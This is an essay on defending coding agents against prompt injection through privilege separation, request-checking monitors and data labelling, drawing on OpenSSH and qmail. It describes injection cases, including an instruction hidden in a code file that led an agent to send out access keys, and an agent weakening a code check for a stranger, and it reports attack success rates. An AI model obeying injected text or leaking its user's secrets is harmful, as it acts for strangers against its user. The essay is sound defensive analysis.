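# What coding agents can learn from privilege separation and information-flow control

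## A coding agent that reads text from strangers

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It reads files, runs commands and changes a software repository in the user's name, with whatever passwords and access keys the user has left accessible to it. Much of what it reads comes from other people, including bug reports, comments on proposed changes, documentation for somebody else's library, and web pages. If one of those texts contains an instruction, the model may follow it, acting for the text's author instead of the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

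Programs that take input from strangers while holding valuable powers are much older than language models. A login server must parse whatever bytes arrive from the internet before it can identify the sender, and a web browser runs code from sites its user has never heard of. Engineers developed two families of defence for such programs. Privilege separation splits a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input holds few powers and must request the rest from another part. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs use the data, and checks them wherever the data could have an effect. Working systems have used both for decades, and researchers and AI companies have begun to apply them to agents, though how well they fit depends on how an agent works internally.

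### The loop, and a bug report

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that call tools repeatedly in a loop on a user's behalf, with ordinary software running the loop. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps for some of its own agents. The software runs the model on all the input accumulated so far, extracts the tool call from the model's output, executes it, and appends the result to the input. It repeats these steps until the work is done or a budget runs out.

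The context is all the text the model receives at one step, whatever its source. It accumulates across steps, so a paragraph that arrived at step two is normally still part of the input at step forty. The model never accesses a file or a network connection itself. It emits a request for other software to carry out, so developers can add a check before that happens.

Suppose a stranger reports that a small open-source library crashes when its configuration file is empty. The library's maintainer tells an agent to fix the bug and open a pull request, a public proposal to merge a branch of changed code into the main copy. The agent has a shell, so it can run any command the maintainer could type. It also has a token, a string that works like a password and lets it push a branch and open the pull request. The shell's environment variables, which every program started from the shell can read,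 include a secret for the package registry, the service from which other people download the library. The maintainer put the secret there months ago for a release script and forgot about it.

The context starts with tool descriptions and the maintainer's request. The model proposes a command that fetches the bug report, and the software runs it and adds the stranger's text to the context. From then on, the stranger's text sits next to the maintainer's, and a single command could access the registry secret. The model then proposes to open the file that parses configurations, edit it, run the tests, and push the branch.

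One of two risks is a loss of confidentiality, in which the secret leaks and whoever gets it can publish releases of the library under the maintainer's name. The secret can leak through a pull request, which is public, or through a network connection opened from the shell. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, describes a real case. An instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read access keys from a configuration file and send them out through a network command that the product ran without asking the user.

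The other harm is a loss of integrity, where the agent changes the code in the stranger's favour. The agent might slightly weaken a check, and once the maintainer merges the change, everyone who installs the next release of the library gets it. This can happen without any secret leaking. A loss of integrity is also harder to define than a leak, because a stranger's bug report is supposed to influence the code.

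### Instructions and data in one stream

Other parts of a computer enforce a separation between instructions and data. A processor can mark a region of memory as data and block any attempt to execute what is stored there. A database can take the structure of a query first, then a customer's text as a value that cannot change that structure. A language model has no such mechanism. The software converts the context into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model runs the same computation over the maintainer's tokens and the stranger's.

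Developers put markers around text from outside and train models to give the user's words priority over it. These measures make the model likely to follow that priority but don't guarantee it. Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine building a memory defence on a hardware data mark that worked only some of the time. If a gatekeeper decides correctly 99% of the time, attackers can search for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

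A good coding agent follows some instructions that arrive from outside, such as tool documentation and the steps in a bug report for reproducing a crash, so training models to ignore all such instructions would not help. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that an injection differs from a legitimate adjustment of the task in where the triggering text came from and how much it changes the task. A model has to infer both the source and the extent of the change from the text.

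Training has still moved the numbers a long way. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained in order to find weaknesses and fix them before release, and says that its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic, in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), gives results on a newer test built with government institutes, other developers and Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public attack competitions. The test uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. An attacker with 15 tries beat Opus 5 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. (Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may or may not include some.)

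The same card has figures specifically for coding. The attacker in these tests was Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks over repeated attempts. Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, and it got 200 attempts at each scenario. "Probes" are additional software that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
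|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

For Opus 5, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes, with at least one in a third of the scenarios. Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in more scenarios with the probes on, presumably by chance, so small differences here mean little. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the deployment and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. That reasoning fits many products, but it fits the maintainer less well, because the repository is public and the agent is on sale, so a stranger can rehearse on a private copy as often as he likes. He can also spread his attempts across many repositories.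 On the test with 1,130 attacks, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held for bug reports, someone who filed one at each of a thousand repositories would expect two successes.

One reason for more hope is that with all of Opus 5's safeguards on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated this as a major result because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card.

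Results of this kind depend heavily on the attacker, however. In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set 16 cooperating agents to search for injections in 100 synthetic scenarios of simple tool use, with 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted every attack in 87 scenarios through the first 150 tries, but in only 66 through all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 10, and three open-weight models in one each. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted every attempt through 150 tries. Argon also looks close to safe in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of test results, where attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

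The DeepMind test differs from coding work, and the team had switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model. But the attacker's goal was always harmless and unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while the model was booking a tutor, and this makes the test more relevant to the maintainer. A model may refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but to refuse to log the reading it has to recognise that the request did not come from the user. An edit that weakens a check in a parser looks like any other edit, so resistance to obviously malicious requests is probably a poor guide to the risk of the integrity harm.

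More training of the same kind may not close the gap either. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a study in which researchers retrained a small model on the output of two attack tools. New attacks succeeded against the version trained on 7,132 successful attacks in up to 19 of 40 hard tasks, compared with up to 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The researchers attribute this to the larger set consisting mostly of rewordings. The sample is tiny, but the version trained on the larger set did worse in three of their four set-ups.

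Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more firmly that system designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security outside it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

The oldest relevant rule is least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave it its standard form in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires. Fixing a crash requires the repository, the tests and the token. It does not require the registry secret, so the maintainer should start the agent in an environment without it. (Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, later objected that cutting a program's privileges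 is a different thing from cutting the amount of code one has to trust.)

The rule is hard to apply to agents because the permissions they need change with each request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list its permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on a certain issue that the work is done. The agent needs to reach that issue and write in its comment box, and needs nothing else in the user's account. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by now its context contains text from strangers. A person or program has to derive each new set of permissions from the user's request in English, without letting the strangers' text influence the result.

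Privilege separation changes the structure of the program as well as its permissions. The maintainer could run the model and its shell in a process that holds no token. When the patch is ready, that process hands it to a monitor, a small privileged part that checks requests and carries them out. The monitor holds the token and might accept only pushes to new branches, never to the main one. Even if an injected instruction takes over the whole exposed process, that process can use the token only through requests the monitor accepts. The monitor, the operating system and anything else that keeps the two parts separate become trusted code, meaning code whose errors can violate the user's security requirements. Security people call all of this code the trusted computing base and try to keep it small.

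The monitor receives a well-formed request to push a patch. The request doesn't show whether the stranger's text influenced the patch or whether the patch contains the secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sorts eleven real attacks on agents by the principles they violated. Six violated least privilege, and all eleven violated secure information flow. These counts depend on which attacks the paper selected and how it sorted them, but they suggest that permissions alone leave many attacks uncovered.

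### Following the data

A label on a piece of data records who may learn it (confidentiality) or who may have influenced it (integrity). Real systems use rich labels. In Jif, an extension of Java, labels even have owners, which are principals. A principal is a party whose interests a system protects or whose authority it uses. The maintainer needs only two values for confidentiality and two for integrity. Data is *public* or *secret*, and it is *trusted* or *untrusted*. Untrusted data is data that a stranger may have influenced.

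Labels are ordered from less to more restrictive, with public below secret and trusted below untrusted. Untrusted data is more restricted because fewer things may depend on it. Data may flow to a place if the place's label is at least as restrictive as the data's in both secrecy and trust, so a public note may go into a secret file, but a secret may not go into a public file.

When a program computes something from two sources, the result takes the more restrictive value on each count. Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics of such orderings in 1976, under the name of a lattice model. For the stranger's report and the registry secret it gives this:

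| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's bug report | public | untrusted |
| The registry secret | secret | trusted |
| Anything computed from both | secret | untrusted |

The combined label is stricter than either original label. The pull request accepts untrusted data, such as the bug report, but must stay public, so the combined text, which contains the secret, may not go there. The registry's login accepts the secret, but only a trusted program should decide what to send, so the combined text may not go there either. It can stay in a scratch file on the maintainer's disk.

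When this rule is applied to a model, the software cannot determine which parts of the context affected a given output, because the model mixes them all; *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists disentangling these flows as an open research problem. The safe assumption is that everything in the context affected every output. Once the agent has fetched the bug report, every later command, edit and message therefore counts as untrusted, even a correct fix. If the agent has also printed its environment, those outputs count as secret too, and it can no longer open a pull request. Label creep is the build-up of such restrictions until nearly all data is too restricted to use.

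What does a system gain if it enforces such labels without exception? The strongest answer is noninterference, a property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Run the agent twice on the same request *x*, with two different registry secrets *s₁* and *s₂*. The system has the property if, for every such pair,

public output (*x*, *s₁*) = public output (*x*, *s₂*).

Someone who reads only the pull request then learns nothing about the secret. A model that samples its words at random needs a looser definition, in which each output has the same probability in both runs. Integrity requires that changing untrusted inputs cannot change trusted outputs, so if the stranger rewrites the bug report, the main branch must come out the same.

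A rule that untrusted data must never affect trusted data would forbid the maintainer's task, because a report of a different bug should lead to a different fix, and the fix should end up in the main branch. Practical systems therefore allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification lets confidential data reach more readers than its label allows. For example, the maintainer might let the pull request state whether the registry accepted a test upload, which reveals whether the secret works. Endorsement treats untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The maintainer reads the patch line by line, finds that it handles the empty file and does nothing else, and merges it. This endorses only that patch, for that branch, and the bug report stays untrusted.

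## OpenSSH: a small privileged process that answers a few requests

OpenSSH is software for logging in to Unix and Linux machines over a network. Its server needs the powers of root, the account that can do anything on the machine, to check passwords, prove its identity with a secret key and start sessions as other users. It also parses data from strangers. The original server did all of this in one process per connection, so an exploitable mistake in the parsing code could give a stranger control of the whole machine.

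Provos, Friedl and Honeyman describe in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003) how they split that process in two. The split version had already shipped, and Steves announced in *README.privsep* in June 2002 that OpenSSH now turned privilege separation on by default. Sandboxing the undivided server would have helped much less, because the operating system can't detect whether a client has logged in. The sandbox would have to permit everything the server might do for a logged-in user, so a stranger who took over the server could do the same things.

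### The child, the monitor and the table

For each connection, the server starts a monitor process, which keeps root privileges, and the monitor starts a child process. The child switches to a user ID that nothing else on the machine uses and confines itself to an empty directory where it can't create files. It does both before accepting any data from the network. The child then decrypts, decompresses and parses the client's messages, and communicates with the monitor over a local socket.

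When the child needs something that requires root, it sends the monitor a short message with a length, a one-byte request type and the arguments. The monitor looks the type up in a table. Before login, the table includes these entries:

| Request from the child | What the monitor returns | Once only? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the key exchange | Suitable numbers from a system file | Yes |
| Signature on the key exchange | The signature | Yes |
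| Check of a user name | Whether that user may log in | Yes |
| Check of a password | Right or wrong | No |
| Check of a public key | Whether the user may log in with it | No |
| Check of the client's signature | Valid or invalid | No |

The monitor is a finite-state machine whose current state determines which requests it accepts. At the start, it accepts only the first two requests. After the key exchange, it accepts only a request to check a user name, and after that, only requests that can complete a login. Once a login succeeds, the monitor switches to a second table of permitted requests. If the child sends a request that the current state does not permit, the monitor terminates.

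The monitor also stores the user name it has checked and any challenge it issues to the client, and it compares the client's answer with its own copy of the challenge. A hijacked child therefore can't simply report that the login succeeded. It can still submit password guesses, but the attacker could already do that over the network. It can also open connections to other machines and use up processor time, which Provos and colleagues leave to additional limits and sandboxes.

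The requests come in three kinds. Most ask for information, as all six above do. A capability request returns access to an object that the child couldn't open itself. For example, the user needs a terminal after login, and only root can create one. The monitor creates it and passes back a file descriptor, the handle through which a Unix process uses an open file or device. The child gets that terminal but not the power to create others. A few very old systems can't pass descriptors between processes. On those, the process keeps root after login, according to Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026). OpenSSH plans to drop support for such systems unless their users help to find an alternative (OpenSSH 10.6 release notes, 2026).

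A change of identity is the hardest kind of request. After login the child should run as the user, but a Unix process without root can't change its identity. So the child packs up its state, including encryption keys, message counters and half-processed data, and exits. The monitor then starts a new child, which takes on the user's identity and unpacks the state. Provos and colleagues call exporting the state messy, and they had to write a shared-memory allocator because there was no simpler way to move the compression library's data.

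### A signature without the key

The server proves its identity by signing a hash, a short fingerprint of the values that the two sides exchanged. In the design of Provos and colleagues, the secret key never leaves the monitor. The child sends the monitor the hash once and receives a signature. Giving the child the key would be simpler, but the child could then leak it, and a thief could impersonate the server until an administrator replaced the key, even if the bug that exposed it had already been fixed.

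This limits misuse of the key but doesn't prevent it. The monitor takes no part in the network exchange, so a hijacked child could presumably submit a hash from some other exchange and get it signed. The attacker would gain one signature per hijacked connection, for as long as the bug remained. OpenSSH (2026) applied the same reasoning to a newer feature in version 10.5, which limits each key to one signature when a server proves to a client which host keys it holds.

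A monitor that holds the maintainer's token protects it in the same way, because an injected instruction can't make the agent print a token it doesn't have.

### Cost and benefit in 2003

The split required changes to about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines, plus about 3,000 new lines for the monitor and for moving data between processes. On a laptop of the time, an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767, and a compressed one 0.777 instead of 0.775. Transfers of a 10-megabyte file slowed by less than half a percent. These differences are all smaller than the spread of the measurements. The monitor adds little delay because it handles few requests and never carries the bulk of the data. An agent's monitor would also add little delay, since a model takes far longer to produce a command than a process takes to check one.

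After the split, 67.7% of the lines ran without privilege, counting the cryptography and compression libraries, as did 75% of OpenSSH's own code. Provos and colleagues infer that about two thirds of future programming errors would not give an attacker extra privilege. They call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly over the code.

They also examined five known flaws and found that the split would have contained every one. A faulty check for a known network attack, a bug in the compression library zlib and a bug in challenge-response login had each given, or might have given, root access to people who had not logged in. Two more, in the code for data channels and for Kerberos tickets (a form of network login), had given root access to users who were already logged in. The zlib bug is the most instructive because no audit of OpenSSH's own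 source could have found it. The Kerberos and challenge-response bugs were discovered only after the separation had been built.

If each flaw independently had a 67.7% chance of being in the unprivileged part, all five would be there about 14% of the time. The estimate may be too low, because code that parses network data may have more than its share of exploitable bugs, but five examples are too few to tell. The estimate could also be too high, because a line of privileged code that strangers can reach is far more useful to an attacker than an average line.

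### Flaws on the privileged side

In *regreSSHion* (2024), the security company Qualys reported a flaw it had found in the privileged code of the OpenSSH server, CVE-2024-6387. The server gives a client 120 seconds to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts the process and runs a function that, in the affected versions, wrote a log message. On Linux systems with the common C library glibc, writing that message can allocate memory. If the interruption comes while the process is halfway through allocating memory, its records of memory are inconsistent, and an attacker who has prepared the memory's contents can make the process run the attacker's code. Because no sandbox confined the privileged code, a successful attacker became root without logging in.

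A stranger could use the public-key request to prepare the privileged process's memory, even though that process never communicates over the network. The child parses the client's key and passes it on, and the privileged process parses it again. Qualys sent keys and certificates of up to 256 kilobytes, built so that parsing them would allocate and free memory in the pattern the attack needed. On a 32-bit Debian system in a virtual machine, the attack took about 10,000 tries and produced a root shell in six to eight hours on average. Qualys had not completed an attack on 64-bit systems, though OpenSSH (2024) says in its notes for version 9.8 that it considers one possible.

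Qualys first demonstrated the attack on the first Debian version with separation on by default, where it took about a week, so the flaw already existed when Provos and colleagues published. Mark Dowd reported it in 2006 and the developers fixed it, but in October 2020 a rewrite of the logging code accidentally removed the line that made the function safe. Qualys still calls OpenSSH's design a model, and one flaw of this kind in two decades is a good record. But the flaw shows that a table with few entries isn't necessarily a small interface, because one of those entries accepted a large, intricate object that a stranger had composed.

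The developers had begun to divide the server further before they heard of the flaw. In *Splitting sshd*, Miller (2024) announced the first step on 17 May 2024, two days before Qualys contacted the project, and said the long-term aim was a separate program file for all privileged code. Version 9.8 moved the part that waits for connections into a separate small program, which no longer has to handle the SSH protocol. The fix for the 2024 flaw moved the dangerous logging into that program, where it runs as ordinary code instead of interrupting other code. Version 9.8 also removed the remaining support for turning separation off. In version 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the login code to another program, so that the code most exposed to strangers shares no memory with the code that handles the rest of the connection.

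Every additional boundary creates more data to check. In July 2026, OpenSSH 10.4 added stricter checks on the connection state that the separated processes pass to each other, the same state that was messy to export in 2003 (OpenSSH, 2026). It also won't run if it can't start its Linux sandbox, whereas earlier versions logged the failure and continued.

A flaw from November 2026 had a different cause. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) relays the developers' warning that attackers could bypass password login on some Linux systems, including Alpine Linux. The affected systems use the C library musl and lack PAM, the usual Linux framework for checking logins. According to OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026), the root cause was outside the server. In the 2003 design, the monitor decides whether a password is right, so the wrong answer presumably came from the privileged side. If so, the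 attacker did not need to hijack the child or send an improper request, and privilege separation could not have prevented the bypass.

The developers released that fix within about a day, because they had seen AI agents rediscover reported bugs, sometimes within hours. A short monitor is more valuable when bugs are easy to find, because its owners can search all of it with the same tools.

### A request table for the bug fix

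The maintainer from the first section could build a monitor on this pattern. He gives it the repository and the issue number, say 412, before the model has read anything. The model's commands run in an exposed process that holds no token and no registry secret, and whose only network connection leads to the model. The monitor accepts four requests:

| Request | Accepted when | Limit | What the monitor does |
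|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | At the start | Once | Fetches issue 412 and returns its text |
| Run the tests | After the issue has arrived | 30 times | Runs them in a fresh container without secrets or network, and returns the output |
| Push the branch | After a test run has passed | Once | Commits the tested code to a new branch, fix-412 |
| Open the pull request | After the push | Once | Proposes to merge fix-412 into the main branch, with a title and description from the model |

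In a normal session, the model requests the issue, edits the parser and requests a test run. The tests fail, so the model edits the parser again, and the second run passes. The monitor stores a hash of the code that passed. When the push request arrives, the monitor checks the submitted code against that hash, uses the token to create the branch and moves to the next state. It then accepts one request for a pull request and ends the session.

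If the issue contains an injected instruction and the model obeys it, the model still can't send out the registry secret, because the secret isn't in its process. It can't push to the main branch, because the push request has no field for a branch name. It also can't open a second pull request, because requests must follow a set order and a second one would break it.

The monitor must not run the tests itself. Tests execute code that the model has just written, possibly under the stranger's influence, and that code could read the token if it ran inside the monitor. Pushing is also risky, because many hosting services automatically run the build scripts in a new branch, sometimes with secrets available. The monitor could refuse patches that change those scripts. In both cases, as with the public keys in OpenSSH, the danger comes from what the privileged side does with a request's argument.

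A general request such as "run this command with the token" would save the maintainer from writing a table for each kind of task. Kilpatrick (2003), in *Privman*, built a general monitor for Unix programs, with a configuration file that lists what each program may do. He warns that attackers may reach their goals within an overly permissive policy, and that a correct and minimal policy is hard to write. He also notes that OpenSSH's purpose-built monitor has an advantage because it can allow certain requests only once.

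The fixed order suits an agent worse than it suits a login. The SSH protocol prescribes the sequence, so a correct child never sends a request out of turn, and the monitor can treat any such request as a sign of a bug or an attack. A model that nobody has attacked may still try to push too early, or find a mistake after the push and need to push again. If the monitor ends the session when this happens, the maintainer loses work. If it returns an error and continues, an attacker can keep probing. The maintainer would probably have to tolerate some errors and approve any second push himself.

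### Whose text and whose authority

The larger difference appears after login. Provos and colleagues considered a design with a third process, which would have kept the code that handles encrypted traffic apart from the user's session. They decided that it would add little security. A bug in that code might let an attacker run commands as the logged-in user, but to reach it she must have logged in as that user, and could run those commands anyway. (They make an exception for servers that restrict which commands a user may run.)

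That argument depends on the same person supplying the input and owning the authority. In an agent they are different people:

| Process | Who supplies its input | Whose authority it can use |
|---|---|---|
| SSH child before login | An unidentified client | Nobody's |
| SSH child after login | The logged-in user | That user's |
| Coding agent that has read the issue | The maintainer and a stranger | The maintainer's |

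Security researchers call a program in this last position a confused deputy. The dangerous period of an SSH session ends when the client proves who she is, but an agent has no equivalent moment. Even after the maintainer proves his identity, the stranger's text is still in the agent's context. Having the stranger log in to the hosting service would not help either, because verifying who wrote a bug report does not make its instructions the maintainer's.

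The monitor therefore has to judge requests that combine one person's authority with another's influence, and its checks are weaker than OpenSSH's. OpenSSH's monitor can check a password against its own records even if the child is compromised, but the maintainer's monitor has no way to check that a patch fixes the crash and does nothing else. A patch that also weakens a check still arrives in the right state, matches the tested code and goes to the right branch. The tests offer some protection, but the same process can edit them.

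The maintainer's design keeps the token secret without trusting the model, but the library's integrity still depends on the model, unless his own review catches the model's errors. Shipped products that hand an agent's writes to a separate job have the same limit. This is one reason researchers have tried splitting the agent itself into one model that reads and another that acts.

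## qmail: limiting privileges versus removing trust

qmail is a mail server for Unix that Daniel Bernstein began writing in 1995, because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, the dominant mail server of the time. It divides the work more finely than OpenSSH's monitor and child, with a separate program for almost every step in handling a message. Ten years after version 1.0, Bernstein concluded that limiting the privileges of these programs had done nothing for qmail's security. His argument applies to the maintainer's monitor too, which keeps the token away from the model but passes on whatever patch the model writes.

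### A program for each step

All of Sendmail ran as root, so a mistake anywhere in it could give an attacker the whole machine. Bernstein, in *The qmail security guarantee*, counts fourteen holes found in 1996 and 1997 alone. In qmail, most programs run under accounts with few powers:

| Program | Task | Account |
|---|---|---|
| qmail-smtpd | Accepts mail from other servers | qmaild |
| qmail-queue | Adds a message to the queue | qmailq |
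| qmail-send | Manages the queue and assigns deliveries | qmails |
| qmail-remote | Sends a message to another server | qmailr |
| qmail-lspawn | Starts a local delivery under the recipient's account | root |
| qmail-local | Delivers the message to the recipient | the recipient's |

In *The Security Architecture of qmail*, Hafiz, Johnson and Afandi (2004) work out what an attacker gains by taking over qmail-smtpd, the program that accepts connections from untrusted machines. The attacker can't write to the queue or to users' files, because qmail-smtpd runs under the qmaild account and the operating system denies that account access to both. The worst the attacker can do is pass bad messages to qmail-queue. Apart from a program that starts the system, only qmail-lspawn runs as root, and it has fewer than 500 lines and writes no files.

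In March 1997 Bernstein offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail. He excluded flaws in the operating system or network and attacks that merely overload the server. By 2007 more than a million mail servers ran qmail, and he had not paid the reward.

### What Bernstein credited

In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) looked for the cause of this record and wrote that minimising privilege "didn't help at all". If a bug in qmail-remote gave an attacker the qmailr account, he would not be root, but he could read and alter all outgoing mail. Almost every part of qmail could affect some user's files or messages, so a bug almost anywhere could have been a security hole. Bernstein concluded that he had not removed any of qmail from the trusted code.

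He credited few bugs in little code instead. His measure of size counts each name, number or punctuation mark as one word. In early 1997 qmail had 117,685 words and Sendmail 209,955. By mid-1998 the figures were 124,540 and 232,188. He knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, while Sendmail's release notes reported hundreds in its releases of the same period. qmail had a little over half as much code, so most of the difference must come from fewer bugs per word. (Bernstein was counting the bugs in his own program, and the two had somewhat different features, but the gap is wide enough to survive a good deal of correction.)

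Whether or not dividing qmail into programs would have contained any bugs, it did prevent some, by Bernstein's own account. Each process had few variables and no access to those of the others, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes. Running qmail-local under the recipient's account also let the operating system check permissions. Sendmail checked them in its own code, which had quite a few bugs, and Bernstein had once noticed that it occasionally ran a program of his under somebody else's account.

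### The objection to least privilege

Bernstein calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". His example is a helper program in Netscape, an early web browser, that used the domain name system (DNS) to look up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it couldn't read or write the user's disk. A bug in a DNS library later let an attacker take over the helper, falsify every later lookup and steal the user's web connections, all without access to the disk. The confinement therefore didn't remove the need to fix such bugs.

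*Qmail retrospective* (2025), a programmer's blog post, replies that although someone must still fix the bug, crashing an online shop does much less harm than stealing its customers' names, addresses and card details. Venema (2009), in *Postfix, past present and future*, makes the practical case for Postfix, the divided mail server he wrote. He estimated that before Postfix he made one error per thousand lines of code, and concluded that a designer should plan for failure. Of the 13 official advisories on Sendmail that he lists, 10 describe flaws that gave an attacker full control of the system. Many of those flaws would presumably have given the attacker less control in a divided server.

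Bernstein establishes that a vulnerability is still a vulnerability when the flawed code has fewer privileges. He also shows that the amount of code running as root is a poor measure of risk when the valuable data belongs to ordinary users. But he doesn't establish that containment is worthless, and qmail's record couldn't have shown this, because by 2007 nobody had published a break-in for its separate accounts to contain. The five OpenSSH flaws that privilege separation would have contained are better evidence about the value of containment.

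Much of the disagreement goes away if trust is relative to a particular requirement. A hijacked qmail-remote can't touch root's files, so it is untrusted code for those files, but it is still trusted code for the outgoing mail. Similarly, an agent that the maintainer starts without the registry secret is untrusted code for that secret but still trusted code for the library's integrity.

### The holes of 2005 and 2020

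In *64 bit qmail fun*, Guninski (2005) reported three errors in qmail on 64-bit machines. qmail stored lengths as 32-bit numbers, which wrap around or turn negative when a length runs into the billions. The program could then write outside the memory it had reserved. Guninski exploited one of the errors on FreeBSD, a Unix system, but the attack needed more than four gigabytes of memory in a single process. Bernstein denied that this was a security hole, arguing that nobody gives that much memory to each qmail-smtpd process. In his 2007 paper, he wrote that the closest qmail had come to a security hole was an unchecked counter that Guninski had found.

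In 2020, Qualys, the company that later found the OpenSSH flaw of 2024, came across the same errors. Its report, *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)* (2020), says that the errors also affected qmail-local, which strangers can reach by sending mail. Every qmail package that Qualys examined limited memory for qmail-smtpd but not for qmail-local. With one enormous message, Qualys could run commands on a default Debian installation as any user except root and a few system accounts. Debian issued its advisory, *netqmail security update* (Bonaccorso, 2020), a few days later.

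Bernstein answered that he runs every qmail service with a memory limit of about 12 megabytes and recommends that others do the same. According to Qualys' *Re* (2020), a message to a security mailing list, Guninski got no bounty because Bernstein blamed the operating system's startup scripts. Zalewski objected in *Re* (2020), on the same list, that if a program's security depends on an unusual constraint, its developer has to confirm at runtime that the constraint holds.

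Zalewski has the stronger argument. Bernstein's paper defines a security hole as a software feature that violates the user's security requirements, and a mail server that runs a stranger's commands in its default installation surely has one. The claim that nobody has found a hole in qmail is true only if the memory limit counts as part of qmail. Bernstein's explanation of the record holds up better, since one family of arithmetic errors is very few for 23 years. But relying on few bugs has a weakness, because code can become unsafe without being changed. An assumption in qmail that was safe in 1998 became exploitable as computers gained memory.

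The exploit also provided the test of containment that was missing in 2007. The separate accounts kept the attacker from becoming root, as their defenders would expect. But he could still access the files of nearly every ordinary user, which is the outcome Bernstein would expect. On the maintainer's laptop, the repository and the keys belong to an ordinary user, so protecting root would help him little. Zalewski's rule is more useful to him, and the script that starts the agent could apply it by refusing to run if it finds the registry secret in the environment.

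### One source in, one output out

Bernstein's alternative is to arrange a program so that bugs in most of its code can't matter. He illustrates it with jpegtopnm, which reads a compressed JPEG image and writes out a plain grid of pixels. Before the decoder runs, root sets up a sandbox for it:

1. The process can't open any files or network connections, and it sits in an empty directory.
2. It has a user ID that no other process uses, so it can't interfere with other programs.
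3. It can't start new processes, and it has a fixed limit on memory.
4. It keeps one channel for reading the image and one for writing the pixels.

Suppose a malicious image exploits a bug and takes over the decoder completely. The attacker can make it write any pixels he likes, but he could have got the same pixels without a bug by sending a valid image of them. Taking over the decoder gains him nothing, so its bugs can no longer violate the user's security requirements.

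These are the same operating-system controls that people use for least privilege. The decoder differs from Netscape's DNS helper because an attacker who takes it over can do no harm with the access it still has. The helper handled data about many websites, so an attacker who took it over through one lookup could corrupt the data about other sites. To make the helper untrusted, Netscape would have had to prevent each source of DNS data from changing data from the other sources, which is a much larger job than blocking access to the disk.

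The argument assumes that the user's requirements let whoever supplies the image decide what it looks like, which Bernstein thinks nobody would dispute. It also assumes that the processor doesn't leak secrets between processes, which he admits is debatable. A reader commenting on LWN's *Daniel Bernstein* (2007) added that ordinary accounts could not set up such a sandbox on the Unix systems of the day, which greatly limited its use. The sandbox did work for more than one decoder, though. Ariel Berkman rebuilt a standard Unix picture viewer as a series of filters that a user can confine this way.

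### Keeping sources apart for longer

Many programs have to combine data from several sources, and Bernstein recommends that they delay the merge. A mail reader, for example, shows a list of subject lines, and each sender should be able to control only his own. If the program builds the list before decoding, shortening and formatting the lines, a bug in any of those steps could let one sender alter another's line.

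If the program instead processes each subject line separately and assembles the list at the end, every step before the assembly handles data from a single source. Each of those steps can run in a sandbox like the decoder's, and only the short piece of code that assembles the list has to be correct. Bernstein suggests the same approach to cross-site scripting, an attack in which text from one source runs as code in a web page that also contains other people's data. If servers kept the sources apart until the browser merged them, only the merging code would need care.

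A coding agent merges all its sources in one context at the start, so the model is trusted code for everything it does afterward. qmail could rely on trusted code because that code was small and one careful programmer had kept the bugs out, but nobody can review a model's billions of weights that way.

### Which outputs may the stranger control?

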